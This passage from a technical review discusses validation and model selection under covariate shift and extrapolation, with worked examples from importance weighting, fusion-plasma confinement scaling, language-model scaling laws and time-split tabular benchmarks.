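|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 102 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 207 |
| 4 | 4 | 77 | 296 |

Random validation chose almost the same small penalty every time because it does not use the target. The true weights moved the choice in the right direction, but the remaining gap grew from 56 to 219 as the target widened. Kouw and Loog also tried four ways of estimating the weights. At a variance of 4, these gave average penalties between −14 and 64, so all fell short of the true weights.

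Random validation could also set the penalty too high. When the target classes had a variance of 0.5, it chose a penalty of 3, but the best penalty was −24.

Noise in the weights is one likely reason for the shortfall. The weights have finite variance only if the target's variance is less than about twice the source's. At target variances of 3 and 4, the weights' variance is infinite, and rare points far from the centre can dominate the score.

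The other likely reason is that the relation between input and class also changed. Kouw and Loog explain how to keep that relation fixed, but they describe the target classes as having the same centres and a larger variance. If the classes were normal with those variances, an input of 2 would belong to the upper class with probability 98% in the source and 73% in a target with variance 4. This change violates the covariate shift assumption, and weighting the inputs cannot correct it.

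The published numbers fit this explanation. With 100 training points, the fitted slope is about $100/(200+\lambda)$. The best slope for normal target classes with variance $v$ is $1/(1+v)$, so the best penalty is

$$\lambda = 100(v-1),$$

or 100, 200 and 300 for variances of 2, 3 and 4. These are almost exactly the best penalties in the table. If the relation had stayed fixed, the best penalties would have been about 44, 75 and 102, and the true weights selected 46, 72 and 77. The formula fits less well for target variances below 1, so the explanation is not certain. But the experiment probably understates how well true weights work under pure covariate shift.

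Even a partial correction can help. By the same calculation, at a target variance of 4, the mean squared error is about 1.22 with the penalty chosen by random validation, 0.93 with the one chosen by weighted validation, and 0.80 with the best penalty. Weighting therefore removes about 70% of the avoidable error.

Kouw and Loog repeated the test on records of heart disease from four hospitals, using each hospital as the source for each of the others. With random validation, the chosen penalties averaged between 0 and 5 for all 12 pairs. The best penalty for the target was at least 289 in ten pairs, and in seven of those it was 500, the highest value allowed. Estimated weights raised the chosen penalty to 44 at most. In the other two pairs, between Virginia and Switzerland, the best penalty averaged below zero but varied widely between repetitions. Covariate shift is only an assumption for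 these data, since patients with the same symptoms may have had different rates of disease at different hospitals.

### Making the weighted score less noisy

Capping the largest weights would reduce the noise, but it also biases the score. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2019) proposes a correction based on the fact that the weights average 1 under the source distribution. If a particular sample has an average weight of 1.3, it happens to contain too many heavily weighted points, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. The corrected score is

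$$\widehat R_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w(x_i)\,\ell_i - \beta\,\big(w(x_i)-1\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss at point $i$. Statisticians call the subtracted term a control variate. For any fixed $\beta$, its mean is zero, so the score stays unbiased. The best $\beta$ is the slope from a regression of the weighted losses on the weights. It multiplies the variance of the score by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 would remove 81% of the variance. In practice the analyst estimates $\beta$ from the same data, which introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

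The paper tested the correction on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 50 source points. On average, it made almost no difference to the target risk of the selected model. In the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights, ordinary weighted validation did much worse than usual, while the corrected version did not. In a test that predicted high-ozone days from weather records, the correction also lowered the average risk over all datasets. The correction therefore mainly protects against occasional bad samples, and it cannot estimate a model's loss in a region with no data.

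### Weighting by learned features

For images and other high-dimensional inputs, source and target data may barely overlap. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed deep embedded validation, which computes the weights from a neural network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. A small classifier separates source features from target features, Bayes' rule turns its output into weights, and a control variate reduces the noise in the resulting error estimate.

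You et al. designed the method for domain adaptation, in which a network trains on labelled source data and also learns to make its source and target features similar. If the training succeeds, the source and target features overlap more than the inputs do, so the weights are less extreme.

But the proof of unbiasedness then needs the stronger assumption that features and outcomes are related in the same way in both domains, which does not follow from covariate shift in the inputs. In the two-input ridge example, a network might keep only $x_1$ as its feature. The outcome is $2x_1$ in the source but $x_1$ in the target. If $x_1$ has the same distribution in both domains, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to random validation, even though the model is wrong on the target.

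The weights also depend on each candidate network's features, so they differ between candidates. Less of the noise therefore cancels when the analyst compares two candidates on the same held-out points.

### How the rules compare with an oracle

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared selection rules on 51 pairs of domains from images, text, tables and brain signals. The correlation between a model's validation score and its accuracy on the target was 0.98 for an oracle with target labels, 0.56 for importance weighting and at most 0.06 for deep embedded validation. Models with an importance-weighted score close to 1 had target accuracies from 0.5 to 1.

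The correlations pool datasets of very different difficulty, so they do not directly measure how well a rule ranks candidates for one task. A rule could get a fairly high correlation just by separating easy datasets from hard ones.

In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on a harder problem. They trained neural networks to imitate four kinds of engineering simulation: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. The source and target settings did not overlap. In hot rolling, for example, the networks trained on one range of thickness reductions and had to make predictions for another. They used the selection rules to choose each domain-adaptation method's tuning parameter, which controls how strongly the method pulls source and target features together.

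Setinek and colleagues report results for every rule on hot rolling at the medium level of shift. The table shows target errors averaged over four adaptation methods for two types of network, GraphSAGE and PointNet. The last column shows in how many of the eight combinations of network and method the selected model did worse than the same network without adaptation.

| Selection rule | GraphSAGE | PointNet | Worse than no adaptation |
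|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with target labels | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0 of 8 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.31 | 0.38 | 4 of 8 |
| Lowest error on source validation data | 0.52 | 0.36 | 5 of 8 |
| Deep embedded validation | 1.06 | 1.25 | 7 of 8 |
| No adaptation | 0.26 | 0.31 | |

Good settings were available in every case, but none of the rules that work without target labels found them reliably. Importance weighting did better than source error for GraphSAGE and slightly worse for PointNet. The order of those two rules is uncertain because each combination had only four random seeds and results differed widely between seeds, but it is much clearer that deep embedded validation performed poorly.

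The source errors gave the rules little basis for choosing between networks. The selected GraphSAGE networks all had a source error of 0.020 or 0.021, but their average target errors varied about tenfold, from 0.195 to 1.934.

Setinek and colleagues' summary of all four tasks shows the best pair of adaptation method and selection rule for each network, which can only be found with target labels. This makes the results look more encouraging. In hot rolling, the best pair had an error of 0.199, close to the oracle's 0.195. Across the 13 combinations of task and network, the best pair used source error six times, importance weighting four times and deep embedded validation three times, so the summary does not identify one rule that an analyst could adopt in advance.

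The engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues helps to show when weighting is needed, although it did not test weighted selection. Settings tuned on unweighted source data beat the defaults in 59% of cases on new source data, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift. For these methods, ordinary validation therefore remained useful under soft shift, which weighting can correct. It failed mainly under hard shift, where the source had little or no data to weight.

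Tuning did affect results under hard shift, despite the 49% figure. One method used a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby points and needs a rule for how quickly their influence fades with distance. Choosing that rule on source data improved the method's interval score by 60% when predicting the heating load of buildings with more glazing, but made it 419% worse on data from a ship's gas turbine at higher speeds.

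## Two tests where the direction is known: fusion plasmas and language-model scaling laws

Designers of a fusion reactor know the direction in which they are extrapolating, because the planned machine will have a stronger current or a larger radius than existing ones. Developers of language models also know the direction when they use small training runs to predict the result of a large one. In both cases the target lies outside the source support, where importance weights cannot help. But some labelled data lie closer to the target than others, so near-target validation is possible.

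### A power law with a learned correction

A tokamak holds a hot plasma inside a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The energy confinement time, $\tau_E$, measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. Physicists usually predict it with a power law in nine engineering variables, including the plasma current, magnetic field, density, heating power and size of the machine:

$$\tau_E = C\,x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}\cdots x_9^{a_9}.$$

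Taking logarithms turns this into a linear regression. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted such a law, fixed it, and trained a small neural network to correct it. Let $y=\log\tau_E$, let $f(x)$ be the power law's prediction of $y$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the network's correction. Training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)-\Delta(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta(x_i)^2.$$

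As in Mao and Zheng's method, the penalty pulls a flexible model towards a simple one. If the network could fit any function, it would keep $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the full correction at each training input.

Both sums run over training points only, so the penalty does not directly limit the correction outside the training range. A value of $\lambda$ that works well inside the range can still allow a very large correction beyond it.

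### Choosing the penalty on the inner edge

The database holds 7,546 measurements from 18 tokamaks. Wang and colleagues tested their models on seven held-out groups. Three contain the top 10% of measurements by current, density and heating power respectively. The fourth contains every measurement with a magnetic field above 4 tesla, and the fifth contains every measurement with a major radius (the distance from the centre of the doughnut-shaped plasma to the middle of its tube) above 3 metres. The sixth contains the spherical tokamaks, whose plasma looks more like a cored apple. The seventh contains the 10% of measurements with the most unusual combinations of five variables, measured by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for each variable's spread and for correlations.

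For the high-field group, the other labelled data stop at 4 tesla. Wang and colleagues took the tenth of the training data with the strongest fields as an "inner edge". They fitted the correction to the other nine tenths with eight values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 3. For each value they computed the typical error in $\log\tau_E$ on a random validation set, $E_{\mathrm{val}}$, and on the inner edge, $E_{\mathrm{edge}}$. They kept the $\lambda$ with the lowest value of

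$$E_{\mathrm{val}}+0.5\,E_{\mathrm{edge}}+\max\big(0,\;E_{\mathrm{edge}}-E_{\mathrm{edge}}^{\mathrm{PL}}\big),$$

where $E_{\mathrm{edge}}^{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the power law's own error on the inner edge. The third term is zero as long as the correction does no harm there. Once it does, each further unit of edge error adds 1.5 to the score instead of 0.5.

Suppose the power law has an error of 0.20 on the edge data. A weakly penalized correction has an error of 0.08 on the random validation set and 0.26 on the edge data, while a strongly penalized one has errors of 0.10 and 0.18. The weak penalty is better on the random validation set alone, but its combined score is 0.27, compared with 0.19 for the strong penalty, so including the edge data reverses the choice.

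After choosing $\lambda$, Wang and colleagues retrained the network on all the training data, including the edge, as in forward cross-validation. They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each held-out group, with new random splits of the remaining data.

They tried a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a standard neural network, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curved function for each connection instead of a single weight. They also trained each network to predict $\tau_E$ without the power law. The table shows the mean $R^2$ over the ten repetitions. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the group's average.

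| Test data | Power law | KAN alone | Power law with KAN correction | MLP alone | Power law with MLP correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| High current | 0.62 | −0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| High magnetic field | 0.78 | −7.67 | 0.44 | −0.19 | −0.67 |
| High heating power | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| High density | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
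| Large radius | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Unusual in five variables | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Spherical tokamaks | −0.34 | below 0 | −1.40 | below 0 | −2.41 |

Accuracy on random splits poorly predicted which model would extrapolate best. The KAN on its own was the most accurate of the five models on random splits, by a small margin, but by far the worst at high magnetic field, where one of its ten repetitions had an $R^2$ below −54. The power law on its own was the least accurate on random splits but the best at high field and high density.

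### What the comparison does not separate

With the KAN, the corrected power law beat the network alone on all six groups outside the spherical tokamaks. This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but the corrected model has three things that the KAN by itself lacks: a power law to fall back on, a penalty on departures from it, and a penalty strength chosen partly on the inner edge.

As with Mao and Zheng's auctions, no test compares the same model selected by $E_{\mathrm{val}}$ alone and by the full score. Wang and colleagues do report which penalties the procedure selected. For the KAN correction, the most common choice was 0 or 0.03 for the high-density group and 0.3 for the high-field and large-radius groups. The random validation sets came from broadly similar data each time, so the edge data probably explain much of this variation. The edge data therefore seem to have changed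 the choice of penalty, but this doesn't establish that they improved it.

On five of the same six groups, the corrected power law did worse than the MLP alone. This makes it harder to conclude that either the power law or the edge selection helps in general, since the corrected power law used both.

The clearest failure was at high magnetic field, where both corrections did much worse than the power law on the held-out data, even though the third term of the score should discourage such corrections. This is probably because 82 of the 86 high-field measurements come from one machine, Alcator C-Mod, and the database contains no other measurements from that machine. The inner edge therefore tested stronger fields in other machines, but not the change to a new machine that the target also involved.

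### A gate that shrinks the correction with distance

Wang and colleagues then added a gate, which reduces the correction for inputs far from the training data. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y=f(x)+e^{-\rho s(x)}\,\Delta(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, divided by 9, the number of inputs. Over the training data $s$ averages 1. With $\rho=0.5$, an input at that average keeps 61% of its correction, and an input twice as far away, with $s=4$, keeps 14%.

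After training the network, they chose $\rho$ using only the error on the inner edge. One option was $\rho=0$, which switches the gate off. The final comparison uses the same trained network with and without the gate, so it tests the edge calibration more cleanly than any comparison involving $\lambda$.

At high magnetic field, the gate raised the KAN correction's mean $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.76. It helped in nine of the ten repetitions, but the median gain was only 0.09, so most of the improvement in the mean came from a few repetitions where the ungated correction did very badly. The power law alone still did slightly better, at 0.78, so the gate helped mainly by removing most of a correction that should not have been applied.

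At high current, the gate raised the KAN correction from 0.65 to 0.70 and the MLP correction from 0.40 to 0.65. With the gate, both did better than the power law alone, which reached 0.62. At high density, the most common choice was $\rho=0$, and the gate made almost no difference.

At large radius, the gate lowered the KAN correction's $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.60 and the MLP correction's from 0.65 to 0.57. The power law predicts poorly there, so the gate suppressed corrections that were useful. The most common gate strength for the KAN was 0.5, the same as at high field. The inner edges led to equally strong gating in both directions, although only the high-field direction needed it.

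The make-up of the large-radius group may explain the mistake. Of its 120 measurements, 100 come from the Japanese tokamak JT-60U. Without them, the largest machine left is the European tokamak JET, which supplies 41% of the database. The inner edge for radius therefore probably consisted entirely of JET measurements with nearly the same radius. These could show how well the correction works for unusual JET plasmas but reveal very little about how the correction changes with machine size.

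The gate is also based on the assumption that a correction becomes less reliable with distance. To check this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the power law's squared error from the corrected model's squared error for each held-out measurement. A positive difference means the correction increased the error. The mean rank correlation between this difference and $s$ was 0.14 at high field and 0.01 at large radius, and in both cases the correlation varied widely between repetitions.

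At high field, the correction harmed 74% of the nearest fifth of the measurements and 84% of the farthest fifth. At large radius, it helped on average in every fifth. The direction of the shift therefore mattered much more than the distance within each group. These correlations do not compare training inputs with held-out inputs, so distance may still be a reasonable warning that a model is being used on inputs unlike its training data.

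Every model failed on the spherical tokamaks, with or without the gate. Studies have found that confinement in spherical machines depends more on magnetic field and less on current than it does in conventional ones. The training data contained no spherical machines, so both the correction and the fallback power law were wrong for them. Validating on an inner edge made of conventional machines could not have revealed this.

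### Predicting the next tokamak

Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, used the same database to decide how many variables a power law should contain, and here the validation rule does change the answer. For each number of variables from one to nine, they found the combination that best fitted the whole database. $R^2$ rose from 0.78 with one variable to 0.935 with three and 0.957 with nine, so choosing by fit favours formulas with more variables.

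They then ordered the machines by starting date and predicted each one from the earlier ones. This resembles rolling-origin validation, with whole machines in place of time periods. The typical error was lowest with three variables (current, radius and heating power) and rose as they added more, while bias was lowest with five.

In a second test, Butt and colleagues fitted each formula to the measurements with the shortest confinement times and used it to predict those between the 85th and 95th percentiles. The share of measurements used for fitting varied from the lowest 30% to the lowest 60%. The three-variable formula was not meaningfully worse than the nine-variable one. The four-variable formula failed the same criterion, which suggests that the test cannot reliably distinguish between formulas with similar numbers of variables.

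This second test is also less suited to covariate shift, because it splits the data by outcome instead of by input. Among plasmas whose settings should give long confinement, the training set keeps only those that did unusually badly. That can distort the fitted exponents even if the true relation never changes. Butt and colleagues had also already chosen the variables using the whole database, so the held-out measurements partly influenced the candidate models.

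The choice between three and four variables affects the forecast for SPARC, a compact tokamak under construction. Two standard scaling laws predict a confinement time of 0.77 seconds. The three-variable formula predicts 0.68 seconds, or about 0.76 without its reduction of about 10% for metal walls. Apart from that reduction, going from nine variables to three hardly changes the forecast. Adding the fourth variable, the elongation of the plasma's cross-section, lowers it from 0.68 to 0.58 seconds, or by about 15%.

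### Why a good fit to small runs is not enough

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the number of parameters $N$ in the model and the number of tokens $D$ (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The best-known formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

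The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Developers estimate the five constants from small training runs and use the formula to predict the loss of much larger ones.

In covariate-shift terms, the inputs are $N$ and $D$, the small runs are the source and the large run is the target. The relation between scale and loss stays the same only if the developer keeps the same training recipe. Bryant and Liu (2026) state in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fitted formula applies to one family of models, one distribution of training data and one way of training.

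Two curves can be almost identical on the small runs and diverge on the large ones. Suppose a developer has runs with compute $x$ between 1 and 100, in arbitrary units, and considers

$$L_1=2+x^{-0.2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_2=1.785+1.207\,x^{-0.15}.$$

Over that range the curves differ by at most 0.009, or about 0.3% of the loss. They differ by 0.04 at $x=1{,}000$ and by 0.07 at $x=10{,}000$. Reaching a loss of 2.10 takes 100,000 units of compute on the first curve and about 7,700 on the second.

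Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, systematically searched for such alternatives. On simulated data, they found two versions of a scaling law whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the two versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75.

On four real sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for alternative curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's. The compute these curves predicted for a given loss varied by a factor of 14 on one set and 146 on another. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure fitted imperfectly, with an error 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better optimization would narrow the spread, but the simulated example shows that some can remain.

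Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, had already argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their error on larger runs instead of their fit to smaller ones. In their main example, they fitted curves of the form $E+\beta x^c$ to an image classifier's error rate after up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents $c$ from −0.24 to −0.40 overlapped almost completely on those data. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion examples.

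This shows that the two criteria can disagree, but it does not fully test near-target validation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues identified −0.40 using the larger runs themselves. A developer who cannot do those runs has to choose on intermediate ones and hope the choice still holds at larger scales. Testing that strategy requires three sets of runs: small ones for fitting, larger ones for choosing and still larger ones for checking the choice.

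Their wider comparison used about 90 tasks. In most of them, they fitted four formulas to the lower half of each learning curve and measured the error on the upper half, which covers only a doubling of scale. No formula was best in every case, but their own, which adds an upper limit on the loss, extrapolated best on more than 70% of the image tasks. On five language models, a power law without the constant $E$ had errors of about 1.5% to 2.3%, and adding the constant reduced them to 0.2% or less.

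### Do choices made on nearer runs carry over?

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, provide the sets of runs needed to look at this question. They raised the Chinchilla sum to a power:

$$L(N,D)=\Big(\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}\Big)^k+E.$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the Chinchilla formula, in which the gain from extra data doesn't depend on model size. With $k$ below 1, a larger model gains more from extra data than a smaller one does.

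Videau and colleagues compared this formula with Chinchilla's and with Farseer, a nine-parameter formula that *Predictable Scale* (2025) found by searching for the form with the lowest fitting error. They used two sets of runs. One came from the Farseer project and has 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They trained the other themselves, with 134 runs and models of up to 4.9 billion parameters. From each set they held out some random runs, the largest models and the runs with the most data. They also tested on a few "far" runs beyond the fitting data in both model size and amount of data, seven for the Farseer set and three for their own. The table gives the mean percentage error in the predicted loss.

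| Runs | Formula | Random held-out runs | Larger models | More data | Far runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer | Farseer | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Their own | Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Their own | Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Their own | Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

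Accuracy on random held-out runs poorly predicted accuracy at larger scales. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the Chinchilla formula had an $R^2$ of 0.992 and an error below 1% on random held-out runs, but its error on the larger-scale runs was more than six times as large.

A developer choosing between the three formulas would have picked Skaling with either random validation or validation on larger runs, because it had the lowest error in every column for both sets of runs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) similarly reports that one of three other formulas was best both in leave-one-out cross-validation and on held-out runs with more compute. As with the quadratic in the polynomial example, the position of the validation data matters less when one candidate has nearly the right form.

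The order of the other two formulas was less stable. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the Chinchilla formula had lower error than Farseer on random runs, on larger models and on more data, but higher error on the far runs. Choosing between them on any of the nearer sets would therefore have meant picking the worse formula for the far runs. This evidence is weak because there were only three far runs and Farseer's error varied a lot when they refitted it to different subsets.

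### When the way of fitting matters more than the formula

A clearer reversal appears when the candidates include different ways of fitting the same formula. The constant $E$ is hard to estimate from small runs because changes in the other constants can compensate for it. Videau and colleagues therefore tried a fit that removes it. They took pairs of runs in which one had at least as many parameters and as much data as the other, and a lower loss. Subtracting the two losses cancels $E$:

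$$L_j-L_i=\Big(\frac{A}{N_j^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D_j^\beta}\Big)^k-\Big(\frac{A}{N_i^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D_i^\beta}\Big)^k.$$

They fitted the other constants to these differences and then set $E$ to the median of what remained. On the Farseer runs, the errors were:

| Formula and fit | Random held-out runs | Larger models | More data | Far runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, ordinary fit | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
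| Chinchilla, pairwise fit | 0.82 | 1.40 | 2.61 | 0.79 |
| Skaling, ordinary fit | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.32 |
| Skaling, pairwise fit | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.55 |

The two Chinchilla fits have nearly the same error on random runs, but one has three times the other's error on the far runs. On the nearer extrapolation sets, the pairwise fit is slightly better for the larger models, while the ordinary fit is better for the runs with more data.

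Validating all four candidates on either of the nearer extrapolation sets would select Skaling with the pairwise fit. Its error on the far runs was 1.55%, about twice that of the pairwise Chinchilla fit. So near-target validation improved on the ordinary fits but did not select the best candidate. The Chinchilla fit's success may be partly luck, since there were only seven far runs and errors in a formula's shape can cancel at a particular scale. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the pairwise Chinchilla fit had a far error of 3.67%, compared with 0.41% for the pairwise Skaling fit.

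The advantage of the new formula also depends on the data. On the 245 runs from the original Chinchilla project, the estimated $k$ was 0.77, closer to 1. Skaling was slightly better than the Chinchilla formula on runs with more data (0.51% against 0.63%) and slightly worse on larger models (1.28% against 1.16%).

Differences in fitting may also explain why two studies disagree. Videau and colleagues found that the Farseer formula did worse than Chinchilla's on the nearer held-out parts of the Farseer runs. Bryant and Liu found the opposite on held-out runs from the same project, with typical errors of about 0.7% for Farseer and 2.2% for Chinchilla on the runs with the most compute. The studies split the data differently, but Videau and colleagues also say they found the Farseer formula hard to fit. A validation score depends on both the formula and how it was fitted, so a poor score may reflect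 either one.

### The direction of the larger runs

"Larger" can mean more parameters, more data or more compute, and the best formula can depend on which of these the developer wants to increase. Bryant and Liu compared six formulas on nine sets of runs. They held out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute and, in a separate test, by number of unique training examples. The two rankings differ when a model sees the same examples several times.

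Bryant and Liu's formula, which includes a term for overfitting, had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The two exceptions show that the best formula can depend on the direction of extrapolation. For networks that classify handwritten digits, their formula was much better than Chinchilla's at predicting runs with more compute. Its typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.127, against 0.331 for Chinchilla's. For runs with more unique data, Chinchilla's was slightly better, at 0.124 against 0.137. For small language models trained on children's stories, a formula designed for repeated data was best at predicting runs with more compute, and Bryant and Liu's was best for runs with more unique data.

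Videau and colleagues' results show a similar change in ranking. When they held out the largest Farseer models, the Chinchilla formula was more accurate than the Farseer formula. When they held out the eight runs with the most compute at each ratio of data to parameters, the Farseer formula had an error of 0.80% and the Chinchilla formula 2.34%. Developers who plan to increase both parameters and data in a fixed ratio should therefore hold out the runs with the most compute at that ratio, because holding out runs by model size alone may lead them to choose a different formula.

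### Returning the largest run to the training data

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when a scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, errors at the ends of the fitted range harm extrapolation most. The final refit of forward cross-validation therefore matters here too.

Suppose a developer fits such a line to five runs, each ten times larger than the one before, and predicts a run 100 times larger than the biggest. By the least-squares formula, an error in the largest run changes the forecast by the full size of the error, while an error in the middle run changes it by a fifth as much.

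If the developer holds out the largest run and leaves it out of the final fit, they must extrapolate from four runs to 1,000 times the largest of them. If every run is equally noisy, the variance of the forecast rises from 1.8 to 4.3 times that of a single run. Refitting the chosen formula to all five runs recovers the lost precision.

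## How far away the validation data should be

An analyst can use labelled data near the target, such as the largest run in a scaling-law study, to choose a model or to fit it. If they hold these data out for validation, they must also decide how wide a gap to leave between them and the training data.

Suppose a shop has labelled data for days 1 to 100 and needs a forecast for day 130. The final model will train on all 100 days, so it will predict 30 days ahead. Here are three ways to validate the candidates:

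| Training days | Validation days | Average gap from last training day to validation | Average gap from validation to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 91–100 | 5.5 days | 34.5 days |
| 1–40 | 41–100 | 30.5 days | 59.5 days |
| 1–65 | 91–100 | 30.5 days | 34.5 days |

The first split keeps the validation data close to the target, but the candidates predict less than a week ahead on average. A gap that short can hide poor extrapolation, as in the polynomial example, where the cubic still beat the line just beyond the training range. The second split tests the candidates about a month ahead, but on older data. The third tests them about that far ahead on data close to the target by leaving days 66 to 90 unused, but the candidates it compares are trained on only 65 days.

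Which aim matters more depends on whether the analyst will refit the model after choosing it. If the analyst will use the chosen model as fitted, only its errors near the target matter, and the Wasserstein bound applies directly. If the analyst will refit the chosen setting on all the data, validation should imitate the final forecast, including the gap between the training data and the target. For processes that change over time, *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends separating the test data from the model-building data by the length of time the model will run without an update.

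A single test at the right gap can still be unusually easy or hard. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random splits with tests on later days for three models that predict clicks. The measure is AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of clicks above non-clicks and 0.5 for a random one. At one starting date, random splits gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the nearest later day did. At another, the two differed by at most 0.001. Repeating the test from several starting dates gives a better idea of the typical drop in performance.

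### The newest data are also useful for training

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) assembled eight time-stamped datasets from industry, for tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults, delivery times and whether shoppers will redeem an offer. The usual split trains on the earliest data, validates on later data and tests on the latest. The validation data determine the tuning parameters and when training stops.

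Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test period but split the earlier data at random into training and validation sets. Performance on the test period improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, measured as a rise in AUC or a fall in typical error. This would surprise anyone who expects validation on the latest data to work best.

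Cai and Ye suspected two causes. One was training lag, the time between the training data and the test period. The other was validation bias, which arises when the gap between training and validation differs from the gap between training and test. They separated the two with pairs of splits, using three kinds of neural network:

| Change to the split | Held constant | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
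| Training data closer to the test period | Validation and test sets | +1.62% |
| Validation gap closer to the test gap | Training and test sets | +0.59% |
| Validation data before the training data instead of after | Training lag and validation bias | −0.91% |

The largest gain from reducing the lag was 2.19%, for a network that predicts from similar rows in its training data. The largest gain from reducing validation bias was 0.83%, for a network that averages many predictions.

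Nearly all the average gain from a shorter lag came from the house-price and shopping-offer datasets. On the other six datasets, a shorter lag improved performance by only about 0.03% on average, while a better-matched validation gap improved it by about 0.2% (calculated from Cai and Ye's detailed results). So using the newest data for training did not always help more than using it for validation.

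These datasets also do not isolate covariate shift. Cai and Ye say that the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them all change over time. Their follow-up, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), describes the shifts in such tables as mainly changes in that relation. If the same flat costs more each year, a model trained on old sales learns an outdated price. Under pure covariate shift, the old prices would still be correct, and new sales would help mainly by covering inputs closer to the target. The benchmark may therefore overstate how much training lag hurts performance under covariate shift.

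### Validating on the earliest data

Cai and Ye's alternative is to train on the latest data and validate on the earliest, which is about as far in time from the training data as the test data is. To forecast days 101 to 130, for example, an analyst could train on days 31 to 100 and validate on days 1 to 30. The test days are 1 to 30 days after the training period, and the validation days are 1 to 30 days before it.

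This split improved performance by 2.18% over the usual one, almost exactly as much as random splitting did. Again, most methods gained mainly on house prices and shopping offers. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, improved its AUC on offers from 0.576 to 0.620 and reduced its error on house prices by 8.6%. Its average change on the other six datasets was about 0.04%.

The new split also gave more stable results than random splitting. Compared with the usual split, the standard deviation of the results was on average 17% higher with the new split and 154% higher with random splitting. Part of this difference arises because Cai and Ye pooled three different random splits, with 15 runs each, but kept each time-based split fixed. An analyst who makes one random split does face that extra uncertainty, but moving the cut-off date of a time-based split could also change its results.

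Validating backwards in time relies on the assumption that the past differs from the training data in much the same way as the future will. To check this, Cai and Ye measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the inputs at different dates. Inputs from dates separated by equal intervals tended to differ by about the same amount. This pattern was least reliable for datasets with uneven sampling, where equal numbers of rows cover unequal periods.

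Validation data at the same distance can still differ in usefulness. In the polynomial example, each candidate has the same expected error at −1.2 as at 1.2, so validating at either point favours the same candidate on average. But across training samples, the squared error due to the cubic's two extra terms at the target, 1.5, has a correlation of 0.98 with the one at 1.2 and only 0.40 with the one at −1.2. Validating at −1.2 therefore reveals less about whether a particular fitted cubic will fail at the target.

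If the true curve is asymmetrical, even the average can mislead. In the auction example, holding out the auctions with the fewest bidders would favour models that predict the steep part of the curve well, even though the target is on the flat part.

### Why random splitting did well

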